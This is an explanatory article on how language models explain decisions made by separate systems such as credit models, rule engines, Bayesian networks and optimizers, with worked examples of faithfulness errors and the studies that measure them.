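# Language models that explain decisions made by other systems

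## How one system decides and another explains

Many automated systems use one program to make a decision and another to explain it. The first program, the *decider*, might grant or refuse a loan, settle an insurance claim, draw up a work schedule or pick a film to recommend. It may be a rule engine that applies written rules, an optimizer or planner that searches for the best arrangement, or a model trained on past cases. The second program, the *narrator*, is a large language model (a program trained to produce text) that explains the decision to the person affected. The narrator works from the *decision record*, which is whatever the decider leaves behind for it, such as the rules it applied, a solver's output, or a list of numbers for how much each fact about an applicant counted.

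*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) includes a loan refusal decided by one model and explained by another. The researchers trained a random forest, a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees, on 800 loan applications from 1970s Germany. The model estimates the probability that a new applicant is a bad credit risk, and the researchers treated anything above 25 percent as a refusal. The model gave one applicant a probability of 70 percent. A standard method then calculated how much each feature of the application had moved that figure. The researchers gave the three largest contributions to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, along with the applicant's details, typical values among approved applicants, and instructions on content and style. Claude wrote a letter that gave the length of the loan as the main reason for refusal, since it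 was 48 months and the average among approved applicants was around 18. The second reason was the balance of the applicant's checking account. The credit history had counted in the applicant's favour.

At a real bank, this letter would go to the applicant, who might apply again for a shorter loan, or to a clerk, who might confirm or overturn the refusal. Neither can inspect the random forest, so what they do next depends on the letter.

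### What the numbers in the record mean

The contributions in this record are SHAP values, a measure that comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. A SHAP value is a number for how far one input feature moved one prediction above or below the model's average output. To find it, the method adds the feature to every possible combination of the other features, notes how much the output changes each time, and takes a weighted average of the changes. The values then add up to the prediction:

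f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Here f(x) is the model's output for applicant x, φ₀ is its average output, and φ₁ to φₙ are the SHAP values of the n features. Suppose a model gives applicants a 0.30 probability of default on average. For one applicant, loan length has a SHAP value of +0.25, account balance +0.10 and credit history −0.05. The prediction is 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.60. Loan length raised the estimate most, and credit history lowered it slightly. A letter that listed credit history as a reason for refusal would contradict these values, even if it sounded sensible. The values divide the difference between 0.30 and 0.60 among the features, but a shorter loan would not necessarily lower the estimate by 0.25.

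Organisations add a narrator because few people can use such a list. Van den Bulck and colleagues point out that loan applicants, job candidates and students can hardly know what a SHAP value of +0.135 means, so they cannot contest the decision behind it. The same problem arises in medicine. In an evaluation of *NEURON* (2026), a system for explaining clinical predictions, plain SHAP output scored 0.270 on a measure of sensemaking, while the language model's narratives scored 0.793 and still covered about 94 percent of the SHAP weight. Organisations also have a commercial motive. Blue Polaris, a consultancy, proposes that insurers turn the decision log of an automated claim into a readable explanation for the member. The business owners would set the criteria for selecting the part of the log that the language model works from.

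A readable explanation may not be useful, though. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) lists six recent systems that convert SHAP values into prose and argues that such texts serve more as cues for trust than as aids to a decision.

### Where the truth can get lost

Information passes from the decider to the record and then from the record to the text. Errors can enter at either step.

How much of a decision the record captures depends on the system that made it. A rule engine can log the rules it applied, so its record is close to a transcript. SHAP values are a summary that another program calculates afterwards. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, describe a list of such values as "evidence about a model, not a transcript of it". They built a credit-scoring system with a narrator attached and then audited their own work. For the record, they combined SHAP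 with LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the individual case. Across the cases they examined, the two methods agreed on eight of the ten most important features but not on their order. LIME's top feature ranked eleventh in SHAP. A narrator given only the LIME results would therefore have had a different account of the same system from one given only the SHAP values, and careful writing could not have settled which account was better. Designers usually shorten the record too. The German credit model used 17 features, and the narrator received SHAP values for three.

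The narrator's explanation can be wrong even when the record is clear. One applicant in Pratama and Tseng's audit was 34, earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a venture. The decider put the probability of default at 94 percent. In the record, the size of the loan weighed far more than any other factor, as one would expect of a loan equal to a year's income. The narrator's explanation omitted the loan size and attributed the refusal to the applicant's age, income and venture plans, all of which lowered the risk according to the record. An applicant who believed this explanation might apply again for the same sum with a different purpose, and would probably be refused again.

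This was one text by a small model, Microsoft's 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2, and Pratama and Tseng state that a single case cannot establish a failure rate. The case does show that a narrator can have the correct signs in its prompt and still reverse them. Rates vary widely between narrators. Van den Bulck and colleagues tested five, and the share of factors given the right direction ranged from 71 to 99 percent.

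The two steps need different checks. Comparing the text with the record would have caught the reversed factors, but it would not show that a record was misleading if the text repeated it accurately.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers distinguish between an explanation's *plausibility*, which is how convincing it is to people, and its *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the decision. Both terms were in use before 2020, but most later work draws the distinction as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) did in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They found that much of the research on explaining language-processing systems blurred the two, and they thought this was dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.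 They write that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there.

Part of Jacovi and Goldberg's argument applies almost directly to narrators. They consider systems in which a separate component, trained on human-written explanations, writes about another model's decision. This training rewards plausibility but does not guarantee faithfulness. Asking readers to rate the texts does not help, because a reader who understood the model well enough to judge them would not need an explanation. Nor does an explanation have to be faithful to help users make better decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text whenever the model's answer is right, and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because the silly-looking explanations would warn them not to trust the wrong answers,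 even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached any answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation simplifies, so critics can always find a case where it departs from the process it describes. It is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task and kind of case.

Using a separate narrator also requires specifying what its text should be faithful to. A letter is faithful to the record if it gives the same factors, with the same direction and order. It is faithful to the decider only if the record is also accurate. Neither kind of faithfulness makes the decision correct. If a bank's model counted an out-of-date account balance against an applicant, a faithful letter would reveal the mistake so that the applicant could dispute it.

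Van den Bulck and colleagues use the term *plausible falsehood* for a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the record. Such errors are easy to make with their German data. An applicant with no checking account, or with a credit history labelled "critical", sounds like a poor risk, yet in the record both facts counted in the applicant's favour. A narrator that relies on common sense about lending will say they counted against the applicant, and a reader with the same common sense won't notice the mistake.

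### Explanations with and without a record

The German loan letter is a case of *record-based narration*, because the narrator was given part of the decision record. A bank could also give a language model only the application form and the word "refused" and ask for the reason. The model would then write a *record-free justification*, based only on the case and the verdict. It might mention the long loan and the low balance, because lenders often give such reasons. If those reasons matched the record, it would be by coincidence, and the reader could not tell whether they did.

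The position paper *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) similarly distinguishes between predicting a person's decision, producing a rationale for it, and explaining it, and argues that each needs its own evidence. There is good evidence that current language models can predict decisions and produce rationales, but much less that their accounts reflect what actually shaped the decision. The argument also applies to decisions made by machines, where the missing evidence is often easier to obtain because the system can leave a record.

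*Interpretable Recommendations and Parameter-Grounded LLM Explanations with Multi-Graph Attention*, by Leng, Liu and Ruiz, describes a restaurant recommender that is designed to base its explanations on records of how the decision was made. The decider scores restaurants partly through their links to places the customer has already rated highly. For each recommendation, the narrator, a language model, receives up to three of those places that had high weight in the decider's calculation, along with the features that mattered most. It gets no other context about the customer. Before writing the explanation, it must list the restaurants and features it will use on a separate line. A simple program can check that line for names that were not in the prompt, and the system deletes the line before the customer sees the text.

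Leng and colleagues describe three versions that use this same evidence. One fills a template without a language model, and another makes a single call to the narrator. The most elaborate generates several plans and texts and scores them with further model calls, for a total of 22 calls per recommendation with three restaurants, three plans and three texts. The scoring prompt requires very low marks for any unsupported restaurant or feature. It also requires a persuasiveness score, so the procedure selects partly for plausibility. The evidence line can show that the narrator used only permitted names, but not that the text describes their role correctly.

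The two kinds of explanation often mix within one text. Van den Bulck and colleagues gave their narrators the applicant's full profile because a coherent letter needs the actual values as well as the SHAP numbers. The comparison between 48 months and the approved applicants' average of 18 came from that extra material, not from the SHAP values. It is useful context, but a reader could easily conclude that the decider had made the comparison.

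Maes, Michiels and Smets (2025), in *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems*, separate factual errors from unfaithful descriptions of how the system works, and give an invented example of each. In the first, a system recommends *The Bourne Identity* to a fan of *Casino Royale* with the explanation that both films are set in Paris, which is false. In the second, the explanation is that *The Bourne Identity* is a spy film like the user's favourites. This is true of the films, but the system used collaborative filtering, which recommends what people with similar tastes have liked, so the real reason was the behaviour of other users. Maes and colleagues note that a platform may even prefer the false account, for instance to look more advanced or more respectful of privacy.

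In lending, a factual error would be a letter that gives the loan term as 60 months when the applicant asked for 48. The applicant can spot this from the application form. A misdescription would be a letter that describes the applicant's credit history accurately but cites it as a reason for refusal, when it actually helped the application in the decider's calculation. None of the applicant's documents would reveal this. Checking the facts in an explanation is therefore not enough, though it is necessary, because it does not catch this more troublesome kind of error.

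### How this differs from a model explaining itself

Much of the research on language models and explanation concerns a different arrangement, in which a model explains its own answer. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, apply Jacovi and Goldberg's terms to these *self-explanations* and find them highly plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful. In one of their examples, a model judges whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw-in" is plausible. When the two answer options are swapped, the model changes its verdict, and it gives a fluent reason drawn from football each time. Neither reason mentions the order of the options, which was all that had changed.

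Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Plausible to Actionable* why a model's explanations of its own answers are hard to trust and test. The model produces the explanation by the same process as the answer, and has no access to information about how that process went. Asking for an explanation can change the answer. Results can also change when the same input is run again or a comma is removed. These effects undermine the obvious test, which is to change the input cited as decisive and see whether the answer changes, because any change may have a different cause.

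Some researchers have used language models to make credit decisions themselves, which allows a direct comparison in lending. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) treats the reasons such a model gives for its decisions as unverified claims and compares them with SHAP values calculated for the same model. SHAP values are a weaker check on a language model than on a random forest. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) explains that the mathematical guarantees behind Shapley values, on which SHAP is based, assume that the same input always gives the same output, which is not normally true of language models.

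Using a separate system to make decisions changes what an outsider can find out about them. A trained random forest or a fixed set of rules gives the same result on the same input, so an auditor can change one fact, run the system again and attribute any difference to that fact. The system may also keep an accurate record of its steps. If that record can be split into individual facts, a program can check some of the explaining model's claims exactly. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026) applies this to certificates, which are formal records of a proof about a system. One model turns the certificate into prose, another reconstructs the certificate from the prose alone, and a symbolic checker compares the reconstruction with the original, so no human has to judge whether the explanation sounds right. The method has limits even with such formal records,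 and the study excluded one class of certificates because its model could not reliably copy the counts they contain.

Separating the two systems helps whoever checks the explanation. It gives the explaining model no special insight into the deciding system, because the model has only the record to work from, and it still tends to write fluent, reasonable-sounding prose.

### Does a deterministic decider make the explanation safe?

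A deterministic decider, which always gives the same result on the same input, does not by itself ensure that the language model's explanation is correct. Designers commonly consider the arrangement safe, however, because the logic engine produces the result and the language model only puts it into words. Vasileiou and Yeoh come close to this view when they present TRACE-CS, a system that answers questions about schedules. A solver works out the explanation from the scheduling constraints, a language model refines it into ordinary sentences, and they describe the combination as a step towards explainable agents "with correctness guarantees". The guarantee holds for the solver's part, but extending it to the sentence a person reads requires several further assumptions.

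One assumption behind such explanations is that the decider received the right input. Language models often also convert what people write into values that the decider can process. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026), which describes such a system for public services, acknowledges that the rule engine cannot reject a value that has the correct type but was wrongly inferred. Suppose someone writes that they earn "about two thousand a month before tax" and the language model enters 2,000 as income after tax. The engine will apply the rules correctly to the wrong number, and an explanation of the result can still be entirely faithful to what the engine did. The language model can also mistranslate a question, which then gets "a correct answer to the wrong question", as Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) warn in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, a catalogue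 of ways to combine language models with rules. Their main safeguard is to translate the question back and show it to the person who asked.

The view also assumes that the record captures how the deciding system worked. This is reasonable for a rule engine with a complete log. A random forest is just as deterministic, but its SHAP values only summarize how it worked, so determinism doesn't guarantee a good record.

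The narrator's most important task is to preserve the meaning, and a deterministic decider has no effect on whether it does. *Designing Trust-Aware Hybrid AI Systems with Deterministic Reasoning and LLM Explanations*, an engineer's account of one such project, describes a test in which the team ran identical inputs repeatedly. The decisions stayed the same, but the explanations varied, and one cited reasoning that appeared nowhere in the inputs. Tighter prompts and a lower temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a language model's output, reduced the variation but did not eliminate it. Eliminating it would not have ensured that the explanations were faithful. Pratama and Tseng removed all randomness from their narrator, and it still reversed three factors, an error it would have repeated on every run.

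So the common view holds only under conditions that designers can partly create. Handschuh and colleagues want every sentence of an explanation tied to a step in the rule engine's proof, and would reject any text that adds a fact the proof lacks. When the audience and wording are known in advance, they recommend fixed templates instead of a language model. A template can't stray from the proof or add common-sense assumptions about lending, but it will still repeat a wrong input or a poor record.

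## Explaining the output of a rule engine

In a rule engine, an if-then rule matches when the facts of a case meet its conditions. When the engine acts on the rule, the rule *fires* and adds a conclusion, which may meet the conditions of further rules. The engine's log of these steps is usually called a *trace*. Although this log should make decisions easy to narrate, a letter explaining a decision can be consistent with every line of the trace and still mislead the applicant about what to do next.

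### What the trace contains

*Explaining Enterprise Knowledge Graphs with Large Language Models and Ontological Reasoning* (Baldazzi, Bellomarini and colleagues, 2024) works through a small trace from Vadalog, a rule engine used in finance. A trader called EGTech orders 0.3 units of an asset at time 1, when the price is $124, and sells at time 9, when the price is $147. The first rule accepts an order if the market is not closed. The second turns the accepted order into a position worth 0.3 × 124 = $37.20. The third calculates the return on the sale, 0.3 × 147 − 37.20 = $6.90. A reader can see why EGTech made $6.90 by following the trace back through the sale, the position, the order and the prices.

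Logicians call this structure a proof tree. Soufflé and Nemo, two engines for the rule language Datalog, can produce one for any fact they derive, according to *Evaluating a Visual Query Tracer and Builder for Learning Declarative Logic Programming* (2026). The person affected can check the input facts in the tree, and the fired rules show which of those facts mattered and how. The rules shown must be the ones the organisation wrote, but engines often rewrite rules to run faster. *Recovering Explanations from Transformed Rule-Based Ontologies* (2026) studies how to turn a proof that uses the rewritten rules back into one that uses the originals.

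In plain Datalog, the order in which rules fire does not affect the conclusions. Many business engines, however, give some rules priority or stop at the first rule that settles the case, so the order determines which reason appears in the trace.

Defaults need more care because they look like any other value unless the trace marks them. A default is a value that the system assumes when nobody has supplied one. A widely used bank telemarketing dataset records the number of days since the bank last contacted each customer, and uses 999 for customers the bank had never contacted. If a narrator isn't given the meaning of 999, its explanation to one of these customers could easily put the bank's last call almost three years ago.

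Some conclusions depend on the absence of a fact. The engine accepted EGTech's order because the database had no entry closing the market at time 1. Most rule engines treat whatever they cannot find or derive as false, which is called *negation as failure*. An accurate explanation would be that the system had no record of a closure, which is a weaker claim than that the market was open. The engine would also have accepted the order if a fault had deleted the entry. Absences are also hard to show in a graph. The published graph of this trace connects the acceptance to the only recorded closure, at time 5, which is irrelevant to an order at time 1. The logic programming system s(CASP) handles absences better because it returns the statements that support an answer, including the negative ones, as *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*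 (2025) describes.

Language models often fail to identify a missing fact by themselves. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tests GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without giving them a trace, on logic programs that lack a fact needed for the conclusion. In one set of 84 cases where the model correctly answered that the conclusion did not follow, only 34 explanations named the missing fact. Another 21 incorrectly listed provable facts as missing, and the rest were vague or gave no reasoning. In a second set of 91 correct answers, 11 percent named the missing fact. In a benefits office, treating a provable fact as missing would mean asking a claimant for a document that is already on file.

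### One refusal with two reasons

Suppose a lender has two rules. Rule 1 declines applicants whose debt exceeds 45 percent of their annual income. Rule 2 declines applicants who have missed two or more payments in the past year. One applicant earns $40,000, owes $20,800 (52 percent of income), and has missed three payments. The engine tries rule 1 first, declines the application and stops. The missed payments do not appear in the trace because rule 2 never ran.

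The narrator writes, "We declined your application because of your debt ratio." This matches the trace exactly. The applicant pays off $2,800, which lowers the ratio to 45 percent, and tries again the next month. Rule 1 no longer applies, but rule 2 does, and the lender refuses again.

The letter correctly named the rule that fired. The applicant needed to know something else.

| Question | Answer for this applicant |
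|---|---|
| Which rule fired? | Rule 1, on the debt ratio |
| What was enough for a refusal? | The debt ratio alone, or the missed payments alone |
| What would reverse the decision? | Debt of at most 45 percent of income, together with fewer than two missed payments in the past year |

The answer to the first question depends on how someone happened to order the rules. If the lender swapped them, the same applicant would get a letter about missed payments.

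The second question asks for *sufficient reasons*, which guarantee the result whatever else is true. Logicians have a closely related term, *justification*. Yang, Chen and Sattler (2026), in *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs*, define a justification for a conclusion α as a set of statements J that entails α, where no smaller part of J does:

J ⊨ α, and there is no J′ ⊊ J such that J′ ⊨ α

If we count both facts and rules as statements, this refusal has two justifications:

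J₁ = {debt is 52 percent of income, rule 1}

J₂ = {three missed payments, rule 2}

A change in the applicant's circumstances reverses the decision only if it invalidates both J₁ and J₂. Paying off the debt invalidates only J₁. The lender would still have refused the loan if only the debt had been absent, or only the missed payments. So neither seems to have caused the refusal under the but-for test, although each was enough for it.

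A better narrator could not have fixed this letter from the trace alone. The engine would have had to try every rule that could decline the application before stopping. Datalog researchers usually ask for all the proof trees of a fact, and *Recovering Explanations from Transformed Rule-Based Ontologies* describes choosing the most helpful one as a separate research topic. Yang and colleagues kept only the smallest justification for each conclusion in their tests. That simplification is reasonable in a test of reasoning, but in this letter it would hide a reason for refusal.

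The lender could instead give the narrator all the rules and the applicant's whole file, and let it find the second reason. The narrator would then have to apply the rules itself, which is the engine's job. Yang and colleagues tested 2025 language models on building proofs from statements in medical, food and biological databases. Performance fell by up to 47 percent when they added many irrelevant statements, and by up to 38 percent when they removed necessary ones.

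### Reasons that appear in no rule

A narrator can also change the meaning of a complete trace. The letter might add that a 52 percent debt ratio "signals financial strain", but Rule 1 only sets a limit of 45 percent, which the lender might have chosen for another reason, such as the terms of its own funding. If the rule exempts student loans and the letter omits this, an applicant whose debt is mostly student loans will not know to object. "Your debt is rather high" leaves out the figure the applicant needs to reach. If the system assumed that a blank box meant no savings, "you have no savings" presents that assumption as a finding.

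Several of these changes appear in a system built at the investment firm Fidelity and described in *BoolXLLM* (Cheng, Kadıoğlu and Wang, 2026). The decider learns short logical rules from data. GPT-5.2 chooses which inputs to keep, suggests rounder thresholds (400 seconds instead of 393 for the length of a call) and explains the results. In a test on bank telemarketing data, where the task is to predict which customers will take up an offer, GPT-5.2 dropped four of the 20 inputs with little effect on accuracy.

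One of the learned rules predicts that a customer will subscribe if the last call took more than 550 seconds, the bank last made contact within 100 days, or the month is March. The example customer had a call of 141 seconds and a previous contact six days earlier. The narrator correctly gave the recent contact as the reason, but added that it "is a strong signal that the customer is still engaged or reachable", which nothing in the rule supports. In its general explanation of the rule, it suggested that March favored subscriptions because of tax refunds or a more active campaign. It also rounded 550 seconds to "9+ minutes", or 540 seconds, so a call of 545 seconds would meet the explanation's threshold but not the rule's.

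The narrator also wrote that this customer "will subscribe". Cheng and colleagues list six representative rules, and only about 34 to 42 percent of the customers each rule picked out subscribed. The decider did predict a yes, but with much less certainty than the sentence suggests.

The prompt encourages these additions by telling the model to use "business sense". It also gives the model the rules and the customer's data and asks it to classify the customer itself, instead of providing a trace of which conditions the engine found to be true. Cheng and colleagues argue that basing the text on explicit rules keeps it faithful. They measured the accuracy of the predictions and the simplicity of the rules, but not whether the explanations matched the rules.

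Still, readers have good reason to want the explanation the narrator was trying to supply. An applicant who sees only a limit of 45 percent learns very little about why the lender cares about it.

### From MYCIN to XPLAIN

Builders of expert systems ran into this problem in the 1970s. MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford to advise doctors on bacterial infections, had several hundred rules. When it prompted a doctor for information, the doctor could type "why" to see the rule it was trying to apply. Typing "why" again showed the goal that the rule served. The doctor could also type "how" to see the rules behind a conclusion.

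These answers came directly from the program's steps, so they were faithful, but they could include only what the rules contained. One of MYCIN's rules advised against giving tetracycline to children under eight, but the rules did not include the reason, which is that the drug stains developing teeth. William Clancey, who had worked on the program, used this example in 1983 to argue that rules alone leave out much of what an explanation needs.

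William Swartout's XPLAIN, from the same year, kept the missing reasons. It was built around a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. Swartout gave an automatic program writer medical facts and general principles instead of writing the dosing rules by hand. One fact was that high blood calcium and digitalis can both make the heart dangerously excitable, and one principle was to lower the dose when a patient already has a condition that adds to the drug's danger. The program writer derived the dosing program from these facts and principles and saved the derivation. When a doctor asked why the system had asked for the calcium level, XPLAIN could answer from the saved derivation, without inventing a reason afterwards.

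A lender could do a simple version of this by storing with rule 1 a sentence that explains why the limit is 45 percent, for the narrator to repeat. The stored reason might be self-serving or out of date, but it would at least be the lender's own, and an employee could be asked to defend it.

### Templates and free text

Some evidence suggests that language models relay prepared reasons well. *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (Feustel, Rach and colleagues, 2025) compares a system's fixed-template answers with alternatives that an OpenAI model wrote from the same information. The template answers came from 20 exchanges in which people had asked the system about loan or diabetes-risk predictions. A trained model made those predictions, but explanations of a rule engine's decisions can also be worded by either templates or a language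 model.

Nine experts and 11 laypeople rated the answers from 1 to 5. Both groups found the language model's answers more coherent, plausible and useful than the templates'. The experts also found them less accurate, at 3.82 against 4.54, while the laypeople saw no clear difference. The experts' accuracy scores for the model were much lower than for the templates when it had to describe numerical feature contributions (2.35 against 4.55), but about the same when it had to pass on arguments already written in words (4.60 against 4.52). Accuracy was hard to judge, and the experts' agreement on it was close to chance, so the small differences mean little, though the gap on numerical contributions is harder to dismiss.

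Templates for rule traces can be very plain. *HOLogicBench* (2026), a test of logical reasoning, has one template for each kind of step, such as an input fact, a negation or a choice between two branches. Each step appears after the ones it depends on. Few customers would like this format, though an auditor might. A typical line reads "Evidence: has signed contract (input 0) = False."

*Template-based Explainable Inference over High-Stakes Financial Knowledge Graphs* (Colombo and Ceri, 2025) aims for more readable explanations and works with financial rules from Italy's central bank. Its method analyses the rules in advance, finds a finite set of patterns in which they combine, and generates explanations from those patterns. Colombo and Ceri describe the text as comparable in quality to a language model's and guaranteed to be correct and complete, whereas a language model might leave out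 something critical. The method also keeps confidential data away from outside services. Complete here means that the text covers the whole derivation, so a complete explanation of the two-rule loan would still mention only the debt.

Other designs combine the two approaches. In Baldazzi and colleagues' system, a program first uses a glossary to translate the relevant part of the trace into plain sentences, and a language model then improves the wording. The model therefore does not have to interpret logical notation, which can cause errors. *Rule2Text* (2025) used language models to put individual rules into words. Human evaluations of the results were encouraging, but complex rules remained difficult.

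### How well language models narrate a proof

Published error rates for narrated rule traces are hard to find, so a bank would have little evidence for estimating how many of its thousand refusal letters misstated a rule. *ReSS* (2026), which trains language models on the reasoning of decision trees, offers a possible measure: the share of reasoning steps that mention a feature absent from the input, give a wrong value or make a false comparison. This would detect a wrong debt ratio but not an omitted exception to a rule.

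*ProofTeller* (Jobanputra, Kovtunova and colleagues, 2025) studies a task close to explaining a rule engine's output. It gave nine language models correct proofs produced by automated reasoners, 50 each on cell biology, recipes and drone flights. The models had to pick out the key steps, summarise the proof and write a short message for a particular reader, such as a drone pilot. Five people then gave scores from 1 to 5 to texts from four of the models and from two students.

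The students' summaries scored 4.80 for faithfulness, and the models' scored between 3.76 and 4.00. The students' short messages scored 4.96, and the models' scored between 3.67 and 4.44. The model with the most faithful messages, Llama 3.3 70B, had the lowest score for coverage, which required the main conclusion and at least one main reason. Its messages were very short, and a text that omits most of the reasons has fewer chances to get one wrong. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, repeatedly wrote that two categories were equivalent when the proof showed only that one was part of the other. These scores are ratings, not counts of errors, and all the models are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

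The models also tended to choose steps close to the conclusion. In one drone proof, a damaged rotor and a risk of physical damage lead to a damage warning, then to a general warning, and finally to the conclusion, a level 5 warning. A student wrote that a propeller had detached and the drone was unbalanced. One small model wrote that the system had flagged the drone for damage because of a drone damage warning. The model's explanation is faithful to the proof, since each warning follows from the one before, but a pilot learns almost nothing from it. A loan narrator that did the same might tell applicants that the lender declined them because they were ineligible.

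One possible remedy is to shorten the record. In a 2026 follow-up, Jobanputra and colleagues gave two of the models either the full proof or only a justification, which left out the intermediate steps. Seven experts compared the resulting messages in 120 pairs. They preferred the message from the full proof in 40 percent of pairs and the one from the justification in 23 percent, with no majority in the rest. For drones, they preferred the full-proof message in 82.5 percent of pairs, because the proof's intermediate steps turned raw coordinates and speeds into a statement that the drone might crash into a rock. In biology, they favored the message from the justification, because it kept specific details, such as the type of cancer, that later steps of the proof had replaced with general terms. The best record to give a narrator therefore depends on whether the intermediate conclusions are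 meaningful to the reader.

### When the engine calculates probabilities

Some reasoning systems combine probabilities instead of firing rules. A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of events that affect one another, with a table of probabilities for each. Forensic scientists use such networks to calculate a *likelihood ratio*, which measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports one hypothesis over another:

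LR = P(evidence | suspect is guilty) / P(evidence | suspect is innocent)

*An exploratory study of hybrid explanation of Bayesian network derived likelihood ratios* (Keppens, 2026) gives a simple example in which a trace found on a victim matches a suspect. If the suspect is guilty, the chance of contact and the chance that contact leaves a trace are both 0.9. If the suspect is innocent, these chances are 0.01 and 0.2. If the suspect leaves no trace, the chance of a match from another source is 0.02. The probability of a match is therefore 0.81 + 0.02 × 0.19 = 0.8138 for a guilty suspect and 0.002 + 0.02 × 0.998 = 0.02196 for an innocent one. The likelihood ratio is about 37, so the match is about 37 times as probable if the suspect is guilty. The probability of guilt also depends on the other evidence, so this ratio does not mean that guilt is 37 times as probable as innocence.

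Keppens first gave GPT-5.4 the network and asked it to calculate and explain the ratio. One larger network covered traces passing both ways between victim and suspect, in a case where investigators had already found a match on the suspect. The correct ratio for the new evidence was 18.07, but in nearly half of 100 runs the model gave about 390, which is the ratio you get by ignoring the earlier match. In a typical explanation, the model said that the earlier match had made no difference and gave a false technical reason why it should not. In another network, four runs out of 100 gave 1.21 instead of 0.66, which made evidence for innocence look like evidence for guilt.

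Keppens then gave the model the exact ratio and the probabilities behind it, and told it not to recalculate them. The model reported the correct ratio in every run. This is the clearest result in favour of having one system make the decision and another explain it, but it covers only the ratio. Keppens judged the rest of the text from selected examples.

Those examples show how the model's explanation depends on the information it is given. In the network with the ratio of 0.66, a jury has found a defendant not guilty, and a juror then learns that the defendant has previous convictions. Surprisingly, this favours innocence. Guilty people are more likely to have a criminal record, but in this network an innocent person's record also helps to explain why they were charged without hard evidence. Given only the final probabilities, GPT-5.4 wrote a correct explanation that did little more than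 repeat them. When Keppens added figures for how each part of the network influenced its neighbours, the model often described the two opposing effects. Without those figures, it described them only after the user objected that the result made no sense.

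## Explaining the choices of optimizers and planners

A rule engine applies its rules one after another, so a language model explaining the decision can at least follow the steps. An optimizer searches many possible plans for the one with the best score. Its choice depends on the scoring formula and all the constraints at once, which makes the choice hard to explain truthfully.

### Why an optimum has no single cause

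Suppose a factory makes paint and varnish. A tonne of paint earns $5,000 and takes six machine hours and one drum of resin. A tonne of varnish earns $4,000 and takes four machine hours and two drums. The factory has 24 machine hours and six drums a day. If it makes x tonnes of paint and y tonnes of varnish, its problem (in thousands of dollars) is:

maximise 5x + 4y

subject to 6x + 4y ≤ 24 (machine hours)

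x + 2y ≤ 6 (drums of resin)

x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0

This is a *linear programme*. The formula to maximise is the *objective*, and the limits are the *constraints*. The best plan is x = 3 and y = 1.5, which gives a profit of $21,000.

A manager might ask why the factory should make more paint than varnish. The mixture comes from the limits on machine hours and resin together with the ratio between the two profits. If machine hours were the only limit, the factory would make nothing but varnish, and if resin were the only limit, it would make nothing but paint. Paint's higher profit per tonne can't be the reason, because the best plan would be the same at any paint profit between $2,000 and $6,000 a tonne, including $3,000, which is less than varnish earns.

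### Shadow prices and where they stop

A constraint is *binding* when the plan uses everything it allows. Both are binding here. For each one, a solver can report a *shadow price*, which is the gain in the objective from one more unit of that resource. With a 25th machine hour, the factory could make 3.25 tonnes of paint and 1.375 tonnes of varnish, for a profit of $21,750. The shadow price of a machine hour is therefore $750. The same calculation gives $500 for a drum of resin.

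A shadow price is the value of slightly more or less of a resource, not the resource's share of the credit for the profit. A narrator could easily confuse the two here, because multiplying each price by the amount of its resource and adding the results gives the whole profit, 24 × 0.75 + 6 × 0.5 = 21. It might then conclude that machine hours contributed $18,000 and resin only $3,000, even though the factory could make nothing without resin.

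The value of $750 per machine hour also holds only over a limited range. Suppose the manager considers renting a second machine for 20 hours a day. The narrator multiplies 20 by $750 and writes, "Renting the machine will add $15,000 a day." The true gain is $9,000. As machine hours increase, the factory switches from varnish to paint, which needs less resin. At 36 hours it makes six tonnes of paint and no varnish, for a profit of $30,000. It has no resin left, so further hours add no profit. If the rent were $12,000 a day, the manager would expect to gain $3,000 but would actually lose $3,000.

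The shadow price in the record was correct. The narrator also needed the range over which it holds, from 12 to 36 hours, or the result of a second run with 44 hours.

OptiChat (Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues, 2025) answers questions about optimization models for people without training in the subject. In one illustration, a user asks how seasonal changes in orders will affect profit now that winter is coming. OptiChat uses a shadow price to answer that "any unit decrease" in orders leads to a loss of $86.3. The weakness of this answer is that winter might reduce orders far beyond the range where that price holds. Chen and colleagues explain that shadow prices hold only near the current data, and that for larger changes their system alters the figures and solves the model again.

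Shadow prices do not work when quantities must be whole numbers, as with trucks or staff. If the factory could make only whole tonnes, its best plan would be four tonnes of paint, for $20,000. A 25th, 26th or 27th machine hour would add nothing, and the 28th would add $4,000. OptiChat does not give shadow prices for such models and instead suggests that the user name a specific change to test.

### Answering "why not?"

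People often want to know why a plan differs from the one they expected. A *contrastive explanation* compares the decision with a named alternative. For an optimizer, the usual method is to add the alternative as a constraint and solve again. If the manager asks, "Why not make two tonnes of varnish?", the system adds y ≥ 2. The best plan is then two tonnes of each product, for a profit of $18,000 a day, which is $3,000 less than the original plan.

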